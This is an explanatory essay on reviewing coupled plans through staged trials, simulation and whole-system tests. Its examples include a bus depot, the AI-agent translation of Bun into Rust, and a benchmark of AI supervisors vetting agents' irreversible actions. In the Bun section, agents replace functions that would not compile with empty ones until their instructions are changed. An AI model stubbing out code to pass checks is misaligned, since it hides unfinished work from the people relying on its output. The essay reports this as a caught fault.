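A simulation of the depot has to carry the charge left in each battery from one day to the next, or it will miss the shortage on the second cold day. Boeing simulated phases of Starliner's flight separately, which left a similar gap where one phase ended and another began. An AI system can now write a depot simulator in minutes, but if the same system wrote the plan, it may have left the same link out of both. Comparing the simulator with past records and with another team's simulator can help, within the limits that climate-economy modellers have found.

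A staged trial tests the real components on a small scale first, while the old system remains available. The trial also has to reproduce the coupling between components. Suppose the city starts with ten electric buses. On the worst winter night they draw 650 kW, which a 5 MW connection supplies easily, so the trial succeeds. The city would learn about the overload only if it limited the ten buses to 500 kW, their share of the connection.

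Alternatively, the city could add ten buses at a time and watch the load. Each bus draws 65 kW on the worst nights, so the connection can support 76. The overload would appear at 80 buses, but only if that stage included cold weather and the later timetable. A summer trial would show no overload even with all 100 buses.

Waiting for the dangerous combination to occur naturally can take a long time. If it occurs on one night in a hundred, a 30-night trial has about a 26 per cent chance of including it, and a trial would have to run for about 300 nights to have a 95 per cent chance. The city can speed this up by choosing cold nights and cutting the charging time to 5 hours.

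A trial is much safer if the city can reverse it. The city could keep its diesel buses until the end of the first full winter, though it would have to pay for parking, maintenance and insurance on vehicles it may not need. Selling them earlier would save money but leave the city without a backup during the electric fleet's first winter, when conditions are hardest.

### What tests and reading each did for Bun

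Sumner used both staged trials and tests of the whole program to translate Bun into Rust. File-by-file reviews had approved code that didn't run. Bun's tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions and, in effect, use the old version's results as the right answers.

When the tests first ran on the project's servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number had fallen to 23. The new version eventually passed the whole suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor, which reviewers could not have established by reading individual files. Sumner also checked that the tests were really running.

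Reading the code revealed other faults. The AI reviewers saw only the changes, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, then immediately released memory the library still needed. The code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner also read the agents' output and noticed that they were replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. Changing the agents' instructions stopped this within hours, whereas fixing each function by hand would have left the cause in place.

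At least 19 new faults still got through, and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. One appeared only in the released form of the program, in certain React projects, after a particular kind of reload.

Another example shows how two errors can interact. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the translation gave each block a temporary size of 64 instead of 2,048. This reduced the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. It also exposed an old error at the end of the list, which a project would have needed millions of filenames to reach under the original limit. The agents had copied this error from the original code, so a reviewer comparing that part of the two versions would have found that they matched.

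Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, the language of the old version, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million lines of new code. This is a convincing argument against treating the tests as proof of correctness, and the 19 faults support it. But Sumner needed the tests mainly to show that the new program behaved like the old one. Rust's compiler was supposed to prevent many of the memory errors that the tests had missed, although about 4 per cent of the new code was in sections where some of the compiler's checks don't apply. Kelley also calls the code unreviewed, which ignores the AI reviewers and Sumner's own reading. Neither man is neutral, since Sumner works for Anthropic and Kelley had fallen out with Bun's team.

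Small programs can be checked more strictly. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a system that translates small Linux kernel programs into Rust. It accepts a translation only if it compiles, passes safety checks, and passes a check that it is equivalent to the original. When the equivalence check finds an input on which the two programs differ, an agent repairs the translation and tries again. This method requires a working original for comparison, which few plans outside software have.

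Sumner's stages limited the harm from the faults that remained:

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Trial run | Agents translated 3 of the 1,448 files |
| 14 May 2026 | The new version replaced the old one in the project, but not for ordinary users |
| 17 June | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, began using a preview |
| 20 August | Stable release |

Sumner was confident enough in May to commit to the new version but not to release it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later found the unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code. Bun (2026) announced the stable release about six weeks after the date Sumner had first promised. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, treats the missed dates as a bad sign. They did frustrate users, but those users still had the old version, which is the main advantage of keeping a way to revert.

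### Plans that nobody can undo or simulate

Some steps, such as demolishing a hospital or signing a 30-year contract, can't be tried out first. Other plans, such as a new tax, may have no simulator that both sides of the argument trust. Even then, reviewers can often reduce how much of the plan they have to accept untested.

One way to test a coupled plan as a whole is to move its irreversible steps later. An order for 100 buses is harder to reverse than a change to the depot's timetable. The city could therefore run the new timetable for a winter with its existing fleet, and hire a few electric buses to measure their energy use in the cold. This would delay the plan by a year, but the city would know both figures before placing the order.

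A reviewer can also check each irreversible step just before it happens, when more of the facts are known. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this with AI agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. A supervising model reviewed each refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment before the agent carried it out, and could replace one action per run. The researchers then restored the shop to its earlier state and let the agent continue, five times with the new action and five times with the original. They subtracted the original action's success rate from the new action's to avoid counting recoveries that would have happened anyway.

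The results suggest choosing such a supervisor carefully, because a model that diagnoses failed runs well may not supervise live ones well. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosis but the weakest of the five tested as live supervisors. Similarly, an organisation may be mistaken to hire a reviewer because they write excellent accident reports. The supervisors could change only a single action, so the benchmark doesn't show how well they would handle a fault that needs two changes together.

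The city can also pay for slack. If a 7 MW connection costs €1 million more than a 5 MW one, and an overloaded depot would cost €8 million to fix, the larger connection is worth buying when the chance of an overload exceeds one in eight. The city has to estimate that chance, but it doesn't have to identify every combination that might cause the overload. If slack is too expensive and the plan can't wait, the approval should at least list the interactions nobody has tested, so that readers don't assume the component approvals cover them.

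### An experiment with planted faults

An experiment could measure how much reviewers miss when they review components one at a time, and how much of that they would catch by reviewing the components in groups. Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed below.

Researchers would take realistic plans and plant three faults in each, with interaction orders of one, two and three. An order-three fault would qualify only if an expert with plenty of time could demonstrate it from the three components together but not from any two. They would then assign each plan to three kinds of review:

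| Kind of review | What each reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Component | One component |
| Grouped | One group of linked components, with its contract |
| Whole-plan | The entire plan |

Someone who doesn't know where the faults are should draw the dependency map and choose the groups. Each plan should get the same total reviewing time in every arm, so that several people reading for an hour each don't have an advantage over one. The researchers would record the faults found, the false alarms and how long each fault took to find. A reviewer would get credit only for naming the components involved and explaining how the plan fails, because "these parts may conflict" is true of almost any plan.

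Some plans should contain no planted faults, as in the ReplayRCA benchmark, which includes runs that were going to succeed and penalizes supervisors for every interruption. Real plans also contain faults that nobody planted, so an expert would have to check each unexpected objection before counting it as a false alarm.

Distinguishing a detection rate of 50 per cent from one of 30 per cent takes about 90 independent faults per arm, assuming an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each order of fault needs its own comparison, so the experiment would use 90 plans, each containing one fault of each order. Distinguishing 50 per cent from 40 per cent would take about 385 faults per arm.

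Results from the same reviewer aren't fully independent. If each person reviews five plans and each person's results have a correlation of 0.1, the 90 rises by a factor of 1.4, to about 126. By comparison, each group in the experiment on splitting code changes had only 14 people, all looking for the same three defects.

Component reviewers might do best on order-one faults, because they can read their part closely. If they also found as many order-three faults as the whole-plan reviewers, the case against component review would be much weaker. Grouped review would be the most useful arm for an organisation deciding how to review its plans, since it might catch most of the interaction faults without anyone reading the whole plan. Using AI reviewers as well as people would add little cost. Including both an AI-written and a human-written version of each plan would test whether faults are harder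 to see in AI-written plans.

Researchers can only plant faults they can think of, so detection rates would probably be higher in the experiment than in practice. They could instead take some of the faults from accident reports and abandoned projects, since at least one group of reviewers has already missed those.
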